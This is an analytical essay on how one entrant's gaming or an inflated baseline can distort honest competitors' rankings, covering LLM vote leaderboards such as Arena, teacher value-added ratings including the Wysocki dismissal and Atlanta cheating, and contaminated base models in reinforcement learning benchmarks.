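Simulated copies show what an attacker could do. To find out how much existing models influence each other's positions, Fleisig and colleagues removed families of models, such as all the Claude models, from the same votes and recalculated the scores. They ranked each remaining model only against the others that remained.

Including a single model family shifted some models by one to four places. The Claude family had the greatest effect, probably because its strongest model had 14,000 votes, while the next most-compared model had 10,000. Some models ranked higher when the rest of their family was included. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, ranked two places higher with the other Claude models in the data than without them.

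Removing a model family also removes thousands of votes, which by itself changes the rankings. Fleisig and colleagues therefore deleted equal numbers of random votes for comparison. Random deletion reproduced some of the movement, but the boosts that some models got from the ChatGPT, Llama and Command R families were larger than it could produce. When they repeated the test with single models, including or removing one other model gave 38% of the models a bigger boost than random deletion did in five trials. That share may be somewhat too high, because any of 54 other models could appear to boost a given model by chance, and five random trials are few to compare against.

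Oyarhoseini and colleagues found larger shifts when they looked for the most influential model in each of seven data sets. In their set of Arena votes, which covers 64 models, removing that model took away 6.2% of the votes and changed the ranks of 28 others, one by ten places. Part of this change is presumably due to losing the votes rather than the opponent. In MT-Bench, where experts judged answers to carefully chosen questions, removing the most influential model took away 30% of the votes but changed no other model's rank. The best predictor of a model's influence was how well comparisons connected it to the others, which fits the finding about the Claude family.

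These experiments don't measure gaming itself, because a model that improves its results stays in the table and keeps its votes. The inflation test would come closer and would be easy to run on these data.

Huang and colleagues found that dropping 0.003% of the votes could change which model came first on Arena. They searched for the most damaging votes to drop, so a random loss of that size would almost never have this effect. The dropped votes can be between any two models, including pairs that include neither contender for first place.

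### The dispute over Arena's practices

Singh and colleagues examined how Arena treated its entrants, using about two million votes on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They disclose that several of them worked at Cohere, an AI company with models on Arena. They made three main complaints: some developers could test many private variants and publish only the best, Arena showed some models far more often than others, and it had removed many models without saying so.

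To test the first complaint, they entered two identical copies of one Cohere model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena, by then called LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the 17-point gap between the identical copies was ordinary statistical noise, because their confidence intervals overlapped. This is correct. Each interval extended about 21 points either way. If these are the usual 95% intervals, two identical models would land about 12 points apart on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable.

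It doesn't answer the complaint, however, because that noise is why choosing among variants helps. The better objection is that the advantage doesn't last. If Arena keeps collecting votes on the published model, the lucky early votes become a shrinking share of its record.

The size of the advantage in the meantime is harder to settle. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives two inconsistent figures: about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. LMArena objected that they had chosen the spread of the simulated variants arbitrarily. LMArena itself estimated an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero with more votes.

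Arena's figure seems more credible for variants of equal quality, but 11 points matters when scores are close. In the September 2026 ranking, 11 more points would have brought the eighth-placed model, at 1494, level with the second. This would have affected the seven honest models above or beside it, mostly by displacing them in the ranking.

The second complaint is about uneven sampling. On their busiest days in early 2025, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of all contests, while the maximum for the small developer Reka was 3.3%. LMArena answered that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, regardless of who made them. This explanation is plausible, but it means that a model that reaches the top by gaming may be shown more often, and the extra votes then increase its weight in every other model's score.

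LMArena has since released its current scoring code, which added reweighting for models with fewer votes. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, says this keeps the scores unbiased however often each model appears. Reweighting should remove much of the problem of uneven pairings, but it can't remove the scores' dependence on a gamed opponent. In the 100-vote example, every pair already counts equally and the order still flips.

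Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that Arena had practically stopped showing, although its public code listed only 47 as retired. They used simulations to show how removing models could affect the ranking of those that stay. In one, four invented models competed on two types of question, first mostly on one type and later mostly on the other. When all four stayed to the end, the scores reflected both types. When one left halfway, its earlier results still counted, and the order of the other three changed. In another simulation, seven models were ranked correctly when every pair could meet, but the four weakest came out in the wrong order when only certain pairs could.

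These simulations fixed every model's quality in advance, so they show that removals and missing pairings can distort the formula's results, not that this happened on Arena. The reply promised clearer labels for retired models, and Arena now keeps a public list of them. Arena may retire a model if several developers offer cheaper models with strictly better Arena scores, so gamed scores could in principle contribute to the retirement of a model whose developer hadn't gamed the leaderboard.

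Singh and colleagues also warned that access to Arena's questions helps developers tune their models to the test. They trained three versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data. The version with none won 23.5% of its comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B on a test called ArenaHard, and the version with the most won 49.9%. Their scores on the general-knowledge exam MMLU didn't improve. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence of how human voters would react. This is a fair reason to doubt the size of the effect. Still, a large gain on questions like Arena's and none on MMLU is what one would expect from gaming.

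### The lack of a documented live case

Nobody appears to have documented a case in which one entrant's gaming reversed the order of two honest models on a live vote leaderboard. Fleisig and colleagues didn't try their manipulations on live rankings, for ethical reasons. Singh and colleagues didn't study dishonest voting, and they had no access to Arena's complete raw data. The evidence for distortion comes from the arithmetic of the scoring formula and from scores recalculated using real people's votes. This is good evidence that distortion can happen, but weak evidence of how often it does.

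The closest known case is Llama 4 Maverick. After testing its 27 private variants, Meta published an experimental version that went public "at the second position on the leaderboard", according to the abstract of Singh and colleagues. In an April 2025 statement reproduced in Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to human voters. The models below it had lost a place to a version different from the one Meta had released for download. It is unknown whether any of those models also changed places with each other.

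An auditor might be able to test whether the choice of version changes the order of the other models. Arena released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests and said that it would add the downloadable version to the table. The auditor could fit the scores once with each version's results, keep all the other votes the same, and compare the two rankings. With so few votes spread over many opponents, a reversal between two models with close scores could easily be luck, so the auditor would need Arena's full record to be reasonably sure.

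## When gains are measured from an inflated starting point

On a vote leaderboard, an evaluator can limit the harm from a gamed model by removing it and recalculating the scores. Baseline inflation, where a gamed score becomes the starting point for measuring someone else's progress, is harder to repair. The best evidence on it comes from schools.

### How a value-added score works

Washington, D.C., hired the research firm Mathematica to calculate value-added scores for its reading and mathematics teachers in grades 4 to 8. Isenberg and Hock (2012), in *Measuring School and Teacher Value Added in DC, 2011-2012 School Year*, describe the method, which goes roughly like this:

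1. Mathematica predicts each pupil's score on this year's test from last year's reading and mathematics scores, with adjustments for poverty, disability, limited English and attendance. The prediction is the score such a pupil would typically get with an average teacher.
2. It subtracts the predicted score from the actual one and averages these differences over the teacher's class. Pupils who spent only part of the year with the teacher count for less.
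3. It subtracts the average result of all teachers in the same grade, so an average teacher gets zero.
4. It moves each result towards zero, and moves it further when the teacher has few pupils, because a handful of lucky or unlucky children can swing a small class. Teachers with fewer than 15 pupils get no score.

Suppose a sixth-grade class has the kind of pupils who usually finish the year 5 points above the city average. Their teacher is average if they do the same, but below average if they finish only 3 points above it, even though the class still beat the city average.

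The more weight a prediction gives to the previous year's score, the more an inflated baseline matters. For reading in 2011–12, each extra point on the previous year's reading test raised the prediction by 0.601 points, and each extra point in mathematics raised it by 0.159. The predictions for two pupils who were 10 points apart in reading but otherwise alike therefore differed by about 6 points. For mathematics, the weights were 0.712 on the previous year's mathematics score and 0.100 on reading.

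These weights are fairly typical. *Value-Added Modeling* (Koedel, Mihaly and Rockoff, 2015) puts the usual weight on the earlier score at 0.6 to 0.8, before any correction for errors in the test. It also describes a simpler gain-score model, which subtracts last year's score from this year's. This fixes the weight at 1, so every unearned point in last year's score lowers the next teacher's measured gain by a full point.

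Mathematica corrected for errors in the old test, but the correction doesn't protect teachers against cheating. Luck in last year's scores weakens their relationship with this year's, which makes the weights on last year's scores too small, so the correction generally raises those weights. This is sensible for luck, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out across a class. But altered answers all raise scores, so a larger weight increases the effect of that inflation on the next teacher's rating.

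### Two ways a cheat lowers honest ratings

Suppose ten fourth-grade teachers are equally good and have classes of the same size. Every class averaged 50 last year and would average 50 again this year without cheating. One teacher changes wrong answers to right ones and raises the class average to 60. The average for the ten classes rises to 51, so the nine honest teachers are now one point below average, even though their pupils did exactly as well as predicted.

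A year later the same pupils are in fifth grade and nobody cheats. Nine of the classes averaged 50 in fourth grade, and the tenth had an inflated average of 60. If each earlier point adds 0.7 to the prediction, the tenth class is predicted to average 57. It averages 50, so its teacher falls 7 points short. This also lowers the average for the ten teachers by 0.7 points, which makes the other nine look slightly better than they are.

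| | Fourth grade, year of the cheating | Fifth grade, the year after |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher of the class with altered answers | +9 | −6.3 |
| Each of the other nine teachers | −1 | +0.7 |

The first year's harm is spread over everyone in the grade, while almost all of the second year's harm falls on one teacher. The contrast is greater in a real city. Washington's 2011–12 scores covered 504 reading teachers, or about 100 per grade, so 10 unearned points in one class would lower each colleague's score by only about 0.1. The teacher who inherited the class would still be almost 7 points below average. The standard deviation of reading scores among fifth-grade teachers was 3.0 points, so that teacher would rank near the bottom in the city.

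Baseline inflation hurts teachers only to the extent that their pupils' scores are more inflated than those of other pupils. If every fifth-grade class arrived with the same 10 unearned points, all the teachers would miss their predictions by the same amount, and subtracting the average miss would remove the error. Cheating can therefore do more harm to the teachers who receive the affected pupils when it is rare in a district than when it is nearly universal.

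Inflated scores from the previous year also give the next teacher a reason to cheat. In the example, the fifth-grade teacher would have to add 7 unearned points to the class average just to look average, and the sixth-grade teacher would then inherit inflated scores.

### The dismissal of Sarah Wysocki

The best-known possible case is Sarah Wysocki, who taught fifth grade at MacFarland Middle School in Washington. The district dismissed her in July 2011, after her second year. Bill Turque told her story in the *Washington Post* article *‘Creative ... motivating’ and fired* (2012).

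Value-added scores made up half of Wysocki's rating, classroom observations made up 35%, and her contribution to the school and schoolwide test results made up the rest. In her second year, observers gave her 3.2 out of 4, and an assistant principal urged her to share her methods with colleagues. But her pupils averaged 54.2 out of 99 in reading, below the predicted 59, and 56.2 in mathematics, more than 6 points below the prediction. The district rated her "minimally effective" for the second year in a row, which meant dismissal.

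Fourteen of Wysocki's 25 pupils had come from Barnard Elementary. The test publisher had flagged Barnard as one of 41 schools with unusually many answers changed from wrong to right on the spring 2010 test, which set her pupils' starting scores. That year 29% of Barnard's fourth-graders reached the advanced level in reading, about five times the district average. Wysocki said that some pupils who arrived with advanced scores could barely read. She had written to her principal in February 2011 that she was getting nervous about the upcoming tests.

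Wysocki appealed in August 2011 and set out her suspicions about the Barnard scores in a long letter. The appeal panel, three members of the district's central staff, upheld the dismissal that December. It wrote that "investigations of cheating are outside the scope of the Chancellor's appeals process" and that her value-added score therefore remained valid. But if the panel couldn't look into the starting scores, it couldn't know whether a score calculated from them was valid.

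District officials said that Wysocki should have reported her concerns to the data and accountability office, with the names of the teachers and pupils involved. They said the office had told her so in July 2011 but never heard back. Jason Kamras, the district's head of personnel, called the Barnard data "suggestive" but said nothing could be done without clear evidence. He also said that such a wide gap between observations and value-added scores was "quite rare", and that he stood behind Wysocki's rating.

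This defence has some merit. Any teacher with a bad score could blame the previous school, and a district that accepted every such claim would no longer have a working rating system. But Wysocki's claim didn't rest on her word alone, because the test publisher had flagged the erasures. She was also in a poor position to identify who might have changed answers at another school a year earlier.

The district knew of the general problem before she appealed. Loewus (2012), in *When Value-Added Scores Don't Make Sense*, recalls pointing out in July 2011 that the district was calculating value-added scores with results from about 100 schools still under investigation for cheating. The problem could affect relatively few teachers, because only about 12% had value-added scores.

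Washington later corrected scores when the calculation was wrong. Ujifusa (2014), in *D.C. Discloses Mistakes in ‘Value Added’ Scores*, reports that Mathematica had miscalculated the results of 44 teachers for 2012–13, rating 22 of them too low. The district had dismissed one teacher as a result and said it was trying to reinstate them. Rerunning the calculation can prove this kind of error, but it can't prove that a starting score was inflated.

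### What later inquiries found about Barnard

No inquiry concluded that anyone at Barnard had changed answers, but none seems to have examined the school closely enough to rule it out.

The city's education office, OSSE (2011), ordered an investigation of 18 classrooms with odd results on the 2010 tests and threw out the scores of three. According to the Washington Examiner's *D.C. schools investigate security breaches in 2011 tests*, investigators found evidence of cheating at Noyes and possible irregularities at C.W. Harris and Leckie. The 18 classrooms could have covered at most 18 of the 41 flagged schools, so Barnard was either cleared or never examined.

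The city's inspector general reported in August 2012, more than a year after Wysocki's dismissal. *Report Confirms Cheating at One D.C. School* (Samuels, 2012) describes the office's finding that one teacher at Noyes pointed silently at wrong answers until the pupil picked the right one. The office didn't extend the investigation to other schools, saying that many erasures aren't proof of cheating, that cheating at Noyes didn't appear widespread and that there were too few leads elsewhere.

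The district's chancellor, Kaya Henderson, went much further, saying in DC Public Schools' statement *Chancellor Henderson Releases Inspector General's Report on Testing Integrity in 2010* (2012) that "our gains and our losses are real". The investigation examined one school closely and found cheating there, so it can't support her claim about the other 40.

*Closing Memorandum for File 11-000491* (Anderson, 2013) summarises an inquiry by the US Department of Education's inspector general into whether the city had obtained federal money with false scores. Investigators from two offices interviewed 48 people and confirmed only one instance of cheating on the city's main test, at Noyes. But the memorandum adds that by then nobody could determine what the actual scores would have been.

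*Did D.C. test scores fall as security tightened?* (2011), a *Washington Post* item reposted by the blog Big Education Ape, reports that reading and mathematics pass rates both fell in 2011 at 24 of the 41 flagged schools. This indirect evidence is consistent with earlier inflation, but schools with unusually good results in one year often do worse in the next. The figure also means little without knowing pass rates at unflagged schools, including the share where they also fell.

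However, Mahaley's *2011-12 DC CAS Test Integrity* lists the 38 schools flagged for investigation over the 2011 tests, and Barnard isn't among them. Two consecutive years of erasure flags in a classroom were enough to trigger an investigation, so Barnard apparently had no such classroom. Either its 2010 erasures were innocent or the cheating stopped once the city tightened security.

### How much inflation would explain the gap

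Wysocki's pupils fell 4.8 points short of the prediction in reading. Assume that each point on last year's test adds 0.7 points to the prediction, that the other 11 pupils had honest scores, and that all 14 Barnard pupils had the same number of unearned points, *x*. Inflation then raises the class prediction by

0.7 × (14/25) × *x* = 0.392*x*

Setting this equal to 4.8 gives *x* = 12.2. Each Barnard pupil would have needed about 12 extra points on a scale that runs from 0 to 99. The mathematics gap would have required at least 15.

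The 0.7 is an assumption from the middle of the usual range. Mathematica's average weights for the following year are a reasonable check, because the city made no substantive changes to the method in between.

| Weight on last year's scores | Extra reading points needed per Barnard pupil |
|---|---|
| 0.7 (assumed) | 12.2 |
| 0.601 (2011–12 weight, only reading scores inflated) | 14.3 |
| 0.760 (2011–12 weights, both subjects inflated equally) | 11.3 |
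| 1 (gain-score model) | 8.6 |

Under any weight Washington is likely to have used, inflation could explain the whole reading gap only if it was large and affected most of the 14 pupils. If only seven had inflated scores, each would have needed more than 24 extra points.

But the calculation estimates how much inflation would make Wysocki an average teacher, and a teacher could be somewhat below average and keep the job. Her observations were good and made up 35% of her rating, so a partial correction might have been enough. The size of the correction she needed depends on how the district converted value-added points into ratings.

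The spring 2010 erasures can't explain why her value-added score was also low in her first year, because her pupils that year had taken their earlier test in 2009. Her observers had also rated her just short of effective that year, so a weak start followed by real improvement is plausible. She may also have taught well by an observer's standards while her pupils learned less than similar pupils elsewhere. MacFarland's other fifth-grade teacher, whom administrators also regarded highly, lost their job too. If that class also had many Barnard pupils, baseline inflation would predict this result, but a problem with the school's fifth-grade teaching could produce it too.

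Comparing Wysocki's 14 pupils from Barnard with her 11 others could have separated some of these explanations. If inflated scores explained the whole gap, the Barnard pupils should have fallen short of their predicted scores by an average of about 8.6 points, while the others should have met theirs on average. If both groups fell short by about 5 points, inflated scores from Barnard were probably not the cause. The result might have been unclear with so few pupils, but the comparison would not have required proof of who changed which answers. The district could have asked Mathematica to make it before upholding the dismissal.

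### What cheating in Atlanta did to the pupils

The evidence that scores were inflated is much stronger in Atlanta, because state investigators obtained confessions from teachers there. *The Long-Run Effects of Teacher Cheating on Student Outcomes* (Sass, Apperson and Bueno, 2015), a Georgia State University report for the city's schools, followed the pupils after the cheating ended.

They started with 11,553 pupils in classrooms that the state had flagged for erasures on the 2009 tests. To identify pupils whose answers someone had probably altered, they compared these erasures with those on the 2013 tests, when cheating had apparently stopped. In 2013, 95% of pupils had no more than four wrong-to-right erasures in reading or language arts and no more than five in mathematics. The 7,064 pupils (61%) who exceeded at least one of these limits in 2009 counted as "cheated".

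The count of 7,064 pupils could be too high or too low. Up to 5% of honest pupils in each subject would exceed the limit by chance, so the count probably includes some whose answers nobody tampered with. Counting erasures also can't detect coaching before or during the test, which seems to have been common in grades 1 and 2, where teachers read the questions aloud.

Teachers had altered answers mostly for weaker pupils, so simply comparing these pupils with others would have confused the effects of cheating with differences that already existed. Scores from before 2009 couldn't correct for this, because cheating in some schools may have gone back to 2001. Sass and colleagues instead measured true ability by the 2010 scores, which pupils earned with state monitors in the schools. They then compared the later scores of pupils whose answers had been altered with those of other pupils who had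 similar 2010 scores and backgrounds, first across the district, then within the same 2009 school and finally within the same 2009 classroom.

In reading, cheated pupils later scored 0.06 to 0.14 standard deviations lower than comparable pupils, or about a quarter to a half of a middle-school pupil's normal yearly progress. The losses in language arts were similar. In mathematics, pupils who had been in grades 1 and 2 in 2009 lost 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, but those in grades 3 to 6 showed no consistent loss. Attendance fell by about a day a year at most, and behaviour hardly changed.

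A likely cause is that pupils with inflated scores missed extra help. Sparks (2016), in *Studies*, describes follow-up work by the same team in a second, unnamed district. Pupils there whose scores had been inflated were less likely to qualify for extra support in mathematics for one year and in reading for two. Atlanta responded with a $9 million programme for about 3,700 affected pupils who were still enrolled.

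Because the study compares pupils with the same 2010 scores, it can't count any harm the cheating had done by 2010. If pupils learned less in 2009 because their teachers relied on altering answers, their 2010 scores would already be lower, and the estimates would not include that loss.

The study also contains no value-added scores for the teachers who received these pupils, and no record of any whose pay or job suffered. But it gives two numbers from which one can estimate the effect on them.

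One factor is the size of the inflation. In 2009, pupils in flagged classrooms scored about half a standard deviation higher than pupils in unflagged classrooms at the same schools, or than pupils in those schools a year later. With the 0.7 weight assumed earlier, a class whose earlier scores were all inflated by that much would fall 0.35 standard deviations short of its predicted score. Sass and colleagues put the difference between a beginner and a teacher with five years' experience at roughly 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations. An honest teacher who inherited such a class could therefore show a shortfall several times larger than inexperience alone would explain.

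The other number, the later learning loss, was about 0.08 standard deviations in reading in 2010–11. The study controls for the pupil's previous honest score and background, much as a value-added model does, so this estimate is close to what such a model would have attributed to the receiving teachers. A teacher with a class of cheated pupils might therefore have looked slightly worse than colleagues with other pupils, even after the inflated scores were gone. But the study didn't control for who taught the pupils after 2009. If cheated pupils tended to get weaker teachers later, part of the loss was due to those teachers.

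The Atlanta figures also make it less likely that inflation explains all of Wysocki's reading gap. Half a standard deviation would equal 12 points in Washington only if the standard deviation there was 24 points, which seems wide for a scale of 0 to 99. And if only 61% of her Barnard pupils had altered scores, as in Atlanta's flagged classrooms, each would have needed about 20 extra points to produce the gap. Cheating at Barnard as extensive as Atlanta's would probably have accounted for part of the gap. Without the district's conversion table, it is impossible to tell whether correcting for that part would have saved her job.

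### Base models that have already seen the test

AI developers often report gains too. Many start with a base model, which has learned from a very large amount of text, and train it further in an area such as mathematics. In one common method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts many problems, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeeded more likely. Developers then judge the method by how much higher the trained model scores than the base model.

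If the base model's training text included the test questions and answers, its starting score is too high. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, warns that it is then very difficult to show a significant improvement from further training. The survey does not measure this effect.

The comparison with teachers is imperfect here because a pupil whose answer sheet was altered doesn't know the altered answers and can't repeat them next year. A model that has memorised answers usually keeps at least some of them through further training, so they raise both the earlier and later scores. How much of the real gain disappears from the scores depends on when the model uses the memorised answers.

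Suppose that a model really can solve half of the problems on a test, and that good training would raise this to 70%. Suppose also that some base models have memorised the answers to 40% of the questions, and that these are no easier or harder than the rest. Four outcomes are possible:

| Case | Base score | Later score | Measured gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing memorised | 50 | 70 | 20 | 20 |
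| Memorised answers used before and after training | 70 | 82 | 12 | 20 |
| Memorised answers in the base model only | 70 | 70 | 0 | 20 |
| Memorised answers used only after training | 50 | 70 | 20 | 0 |

In the second case the developer gets credit for only 12 of the 20 points, because training can improve results only on the 60% of questions that the model hadn't memorised. A smaller real gain could go undetected, since a 5-point improvement would shrink to 3 points, about the size of the chance error in the difference between two scores on a 500-question test.

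The third case is most like the schools example. It would arise if a developer trained a clean successor and compared it with an older, contaminated model, or if the new training made the model forget the answers. The fourth case reverses the harm, because the base model has memorised the answers but doesn't produce them, perhaps because it doesn't finish its solutions or uses the wrong format. Training then teaches it to produce them. The developer reports a large gain although the model is no better at mathematics, and an honest rival with a real gain of 15 points looks worse.

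Research on contaminated base models has mostly found gains that look too large. Much of it concerns Qwen2.5, a family of models Alibaba released in 2024. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) concludes that Qwen2.5's training text probably included material from common mathematics tests, such as MATH-500, and that results on those tests may be unreliable. Researchers had reported that Qwen2.5 improved even when they rewarded it at random or for wrong answers. The same rewards seldom improved Meta's Llama models.

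Memorised answers are one explanation for this. Another is that training strengthened problem-solving methods Qwen2.5 already used, which wouldn't require it to have seen the test. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) discusses a version of this explanation, in which a detail of the training algorithm favours the model's existing behaviour. In either case, the gain over the base model is a poor measure of what the model learned from the reward.

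The most direct evidence of memorisation comes from giving a model only part of a question. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports tests in which models saw the first 80% of each problem and had to give the right answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so on 58% of the problems in MATH-500 but on none in AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release. A newer base model, Qwen3-14B, had almost the same results.

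This contrast probably overstates how much the models had memorised. AIME problems are harder than most of MATH-500, so a model would do worse on them even with the full text, and it can sometimes guess the missing end of an easy problem. Still, a drop from 58% to zero is hard to explain by difficulty alone. The paper also reports that several widely cited gaps between trained models and their base models shrank or reversed when researchers compared them under stricter controls.

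There is little direct evidence for the opposite error, in which an honest developer's gain looks too small. None of these studies applies a method with a known real benefit to both a clean and a contaminated copy of the same base model and compares the gains. That experiment would be fairly easy to run with small open models, by training one copy on part of a test first. There is also little evidence on how contaminated starting points affect benchmarks that rank developers or AI agents by improvement, where the error would directly affect the ranking.

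A developer can check its own gain on tests newer than the base model. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* did this for a method that rewards the format and length of answers instead of their correctness. Its base model, Qwen2.5, dates from 2024, so the paper repeated its measurements on two 2025 tests, AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, and on an older test it considered clean. It still found considerable gains.

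Comparing the two sets of gains also indicates whether the old tests understated or overstated the improvement. A larger gain on the new tests suggests that the contaminated starting score hid progress, while a gain that appears only on the old tests suggests that training led the model to recall memorised answers. The tests must be of similar difficulty, since a method may help more with easy problems than with hard ones. Both models must also take the new tests, because comparing the trained model's new score with the base model's old one would reintroduce the inflated starting point.

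## Separating the effect of gaming from ordinary error

Models lose places on leaderboards even when nobody has cheated. An auditor therefore has to know how much rankings change without gaming before blaming a rival's gaming for an honest entrant's fall. Teacher evaluations have the same problem, because a teacher will look worse than before after either inheriting a class with inflated scores or having an unlucky year.

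### What else can move a score

**Sampling error** is the error that comes from which pupils, questions or votes happened to be counted. It can raise or lower a score, and it averages out as data accumulate. **Bias** pushes an entrant's score in the same direction each time, so averaging doesn't remove it. If a teacher always gets the pupils with the most helpful parents, and the prediction ignores parents, the teacher's score is biased upwards. **Instability** is how much scores change from one measurement to the next. Sampling error causes part of it, but the entrant may also have changed, for instance because a developer updated a model without renaming it.

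Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, splits a teacher's result for one year into four parts:

yearly result = true effect + lasting bias + passing bias + noise

Lasting bias comes from the kind of pupils a teacher gets every year, while temporary bias comes from an unusual class in a single year. Noise comes from the luck of individual pupils and from accidents such as a dog barking on test day.

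The bias caused by gaming can be passing or lasting. The bias in a fifth-grade teacher's rating is passing if the teacher inherits altered scores once, but lasting if the fourth-grade teacher at the same school cheats every year. Unlike the other errors, this distortion would disappear if the gaming entrant's results were honest. An auditor therefore can't find it by studying the honest entrant's record alone, and has to change the gaming entrant's results and see how that affects the honest entrant's score.

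### How far teachers move without cheating

*The Inter-Temporal Variability of Teacher Effect Estimates* (McCaffrey, Sass and colleagues, 2009) followed mathematics teachers with at least 15 tested pupils in five large Florida districts from 2000–01 to 2004–05. It correlated each year's value-added scores with the next year's. A correlation of 1 would mean that one year's score predicted the next perfectly, and 0 that it was no help. The correlations were mostly 0.2 to 0.5 for elementary school teachers and 0.3 to 0.7 for middle school teachers, who teach more pupils.

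About a third of the teachers in the top fifth were there again a year later, and about a tenth had fallen to the bottom fifth. Most of the analysis used a test that didn't count towards pupils' promotion, teachers' merit pay or school grades, so teachers had little reason to cheat on it. A fall from the top fifth to the bottom is therefore fairly weak evidence of anything improper.

McCaffrey and colleagues summarise earlier studies that found similar movement elsewhere. In Chicago, 57% of the teachers in the top quarter stayed there the next year and 20% fell into the lower half. In San Diego, 35% of the top fifth stayed there. The performance of salespeople, university staff and baseball players is about as unstable from one period to the next as that of teachers.

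Sampling error accounted for 30% to 60% of the variation in the Florida teachers' scores. Much of the rest was also temporary, and changes in experience or training explained almost none of it. For elementary teachers, averaging several years of data raised the share of the variation that reflected lasting differences from about 0.3 with one year to 0.45 with two and 0.55 with three.

A more stable score can be less accurate. McCaffrey and colleagues tried three formulas for scoring teachers, and one gave correlations about 0.23 higher than the others in middle schools. The true differences between teachers can't depend on the formula, so they concluded that the extra stability came from lasting bias, probably because some teachers always got the stronger pupils. A leaderboard that hardly changes from month to month could have a similar lasting bias.

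Unstable scores lead to wrong ratings. *What Are Error Rates for Classifying Teacher and School Performance Using Value-Added Models?* (Schochet and Chiang, 2013) estimates how often a realistic rating system would misjudge teachers in the upper elementary grades, either by flagging an average teacher as unusual or by missing a teacher who really is unusual. When the system compares teachers with the average, the estimated error rate is about 35% with one year of data and 25% with three, so tripling the data removes less than a third of the errors.

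The choice of formula can also change ratings. In August 2010 the *Los Angeles Times* published ratings that sorted the city's elementary teachers into five levels, using test scores from 2003 to 2009. The formula predicted each pupil's score from the previous year's score and four personal characteristics. Briggs and Domingue (2011), in *Due Diligence and the Evaluation of Teachers*, reanalysed the data with a formula that also accounted for a longer test history, the pupil's classmates and differences between schools. Only 46.4% of teachers kept the same level in reading, and 60.8% in mathematics, although no pupil's answers had changed. Using a 95% interval for each teacher, they also found that between 43% and 52% of teachers were indistinguishable from average.

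An auditor who compares a leaderboard before and after a model suspected of gaming was added should use the same scoring code for both dates. Otherwise, the auditor could mistake the effect of a change in scoring for the effect of gaming.

Briggs and Domingue also tested for bias by checking whether a pupil's *future* teacher seemed to affect the pupil's past scores, which is impossible. It did seem to, especially in reading, so the formula must have counted existing differences between pupils as effects of their teachers. The same test works on a leaderboard. If a method shows that a model entered in May was already lowering its rivals' scores in March, the method is measuring something other than that model's effect.

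### The dispute over bias in teachers' scores

Economists disagree about how much bias remains in teacher ratings that take pupils' earlier scores into account. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, studied more than 2.5 million pupils in New York City, matching most of the records to tax data, to find out how much pupils' scores would rise if they moved to a teacher rated one point higher. The ratings have no *forecast bias* if scores would rise by a full point, and a forecast bias of 10% if they would rise by 0.9 points.

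Randomly assigning pupils to teachers would directly test whether teacher ratings are biased. Chetty and colleagues used staff changes instead. If the ratings are unbiased, when a highly rated fourth-grade teacher leaves a school, the next group of fourth-graders should do worse than the last by the amount the ratings predict. The drop was almost exactly that large, with an estimated forecast bias of 2.6% and a 95% interval reaching up to 9.1%. When the rating formula ignored pupils' earlier scores, the bias exceeded 40%.

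Rothstein repeated the study in North Carolina and at first got nearly the same result. But the method works only if staff changes are unrelated to changes in the pupils, and Rothstein found that the two were related. Where the average teacher rating rose by one point between two groups of pupils, the later group had already scored 0.144 points higher the year before, under different teachers. After allowing for this and including classrooms that the original study had left out, Rothstein estimated the forecast bias at about 15%.

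That figure describes the ratings on average, while a teacher cares about the bias in one particular rating. To get from one to the other, let *r* be the variance of the lasting bias divided by the variance of teachers' true effects. If the bias is unrelated to how good a teacher is, then

1 − forecast bias = 1 / (1 + *r*)

With a forecast bias of 15%, *r* is about 18%, and Rothstein gives a range of 10% to 20% under this assumption. If better teachers tend to get pupils who make them look worse, *r* is larger. With a correlation of −0.3, which another study estimated, *r* is nearly 35%. Without any assumption about the correlation, *r* could be from 4% to 100%.

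The range of 10% to 35% makes the bias seem smaller than it is, because it compares variances. The square roots are about 0.3 and 0.6, so the typical bias would be roughly 30% to 60% as large as the typical difference between teachers' true effects.

*Measuring the Impacts of Teachers* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2017) argues in reply that Rothstein's check on earlier scores doesn't work. The ratings are based on past scores, so one lucky year can raise both a teacher's rating and the earlier scores of that teacher's pupils. Excluding teachers who had taught the same pupils the year before reduced the New York equivalent of Rothstein's 0.144 from 0.171 to 0.052, which is indistinguishable from zero, and hardly changed the estimate of forecast bias. The paper also argues that Rothstein's way of filling in missing ratings creates bias, and that schools with no missing ratings show none.

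Rothstein has an answer to the first point. In North Carolina, changes in teacher ratings also went with changes in pupils' backgrounds, such as eligibility for free lunches, which don't come from test scores. Chetty and colleagues found no such pattern in New York, so the two places may simply differ. (Both sides had also been involved in court cases. Chetty was an expert witness in *Vergara v. California*, where Rothstein testified for the defence, and Friedman worked for Houston's school district when its teachers' union sued it.)

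The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Chetty and colleagues point out that, even on Rothstein's figures, at least 86% of the difference between two teachers' ratings reflects a real effect on pupils. That may well be enough to decide whether a rating policy would raise average achievement. But they concede that their design doesn't measure the bias in individual teachers' scores. If schools reliably gave weaker teachers easier pupils, forecast bias could be zero while many individual ratings were wrong. Rothstein's estimate of 10% to 35% is more relevant to what happens to one honest teacher, though it depends heavily on an assumed correlation.

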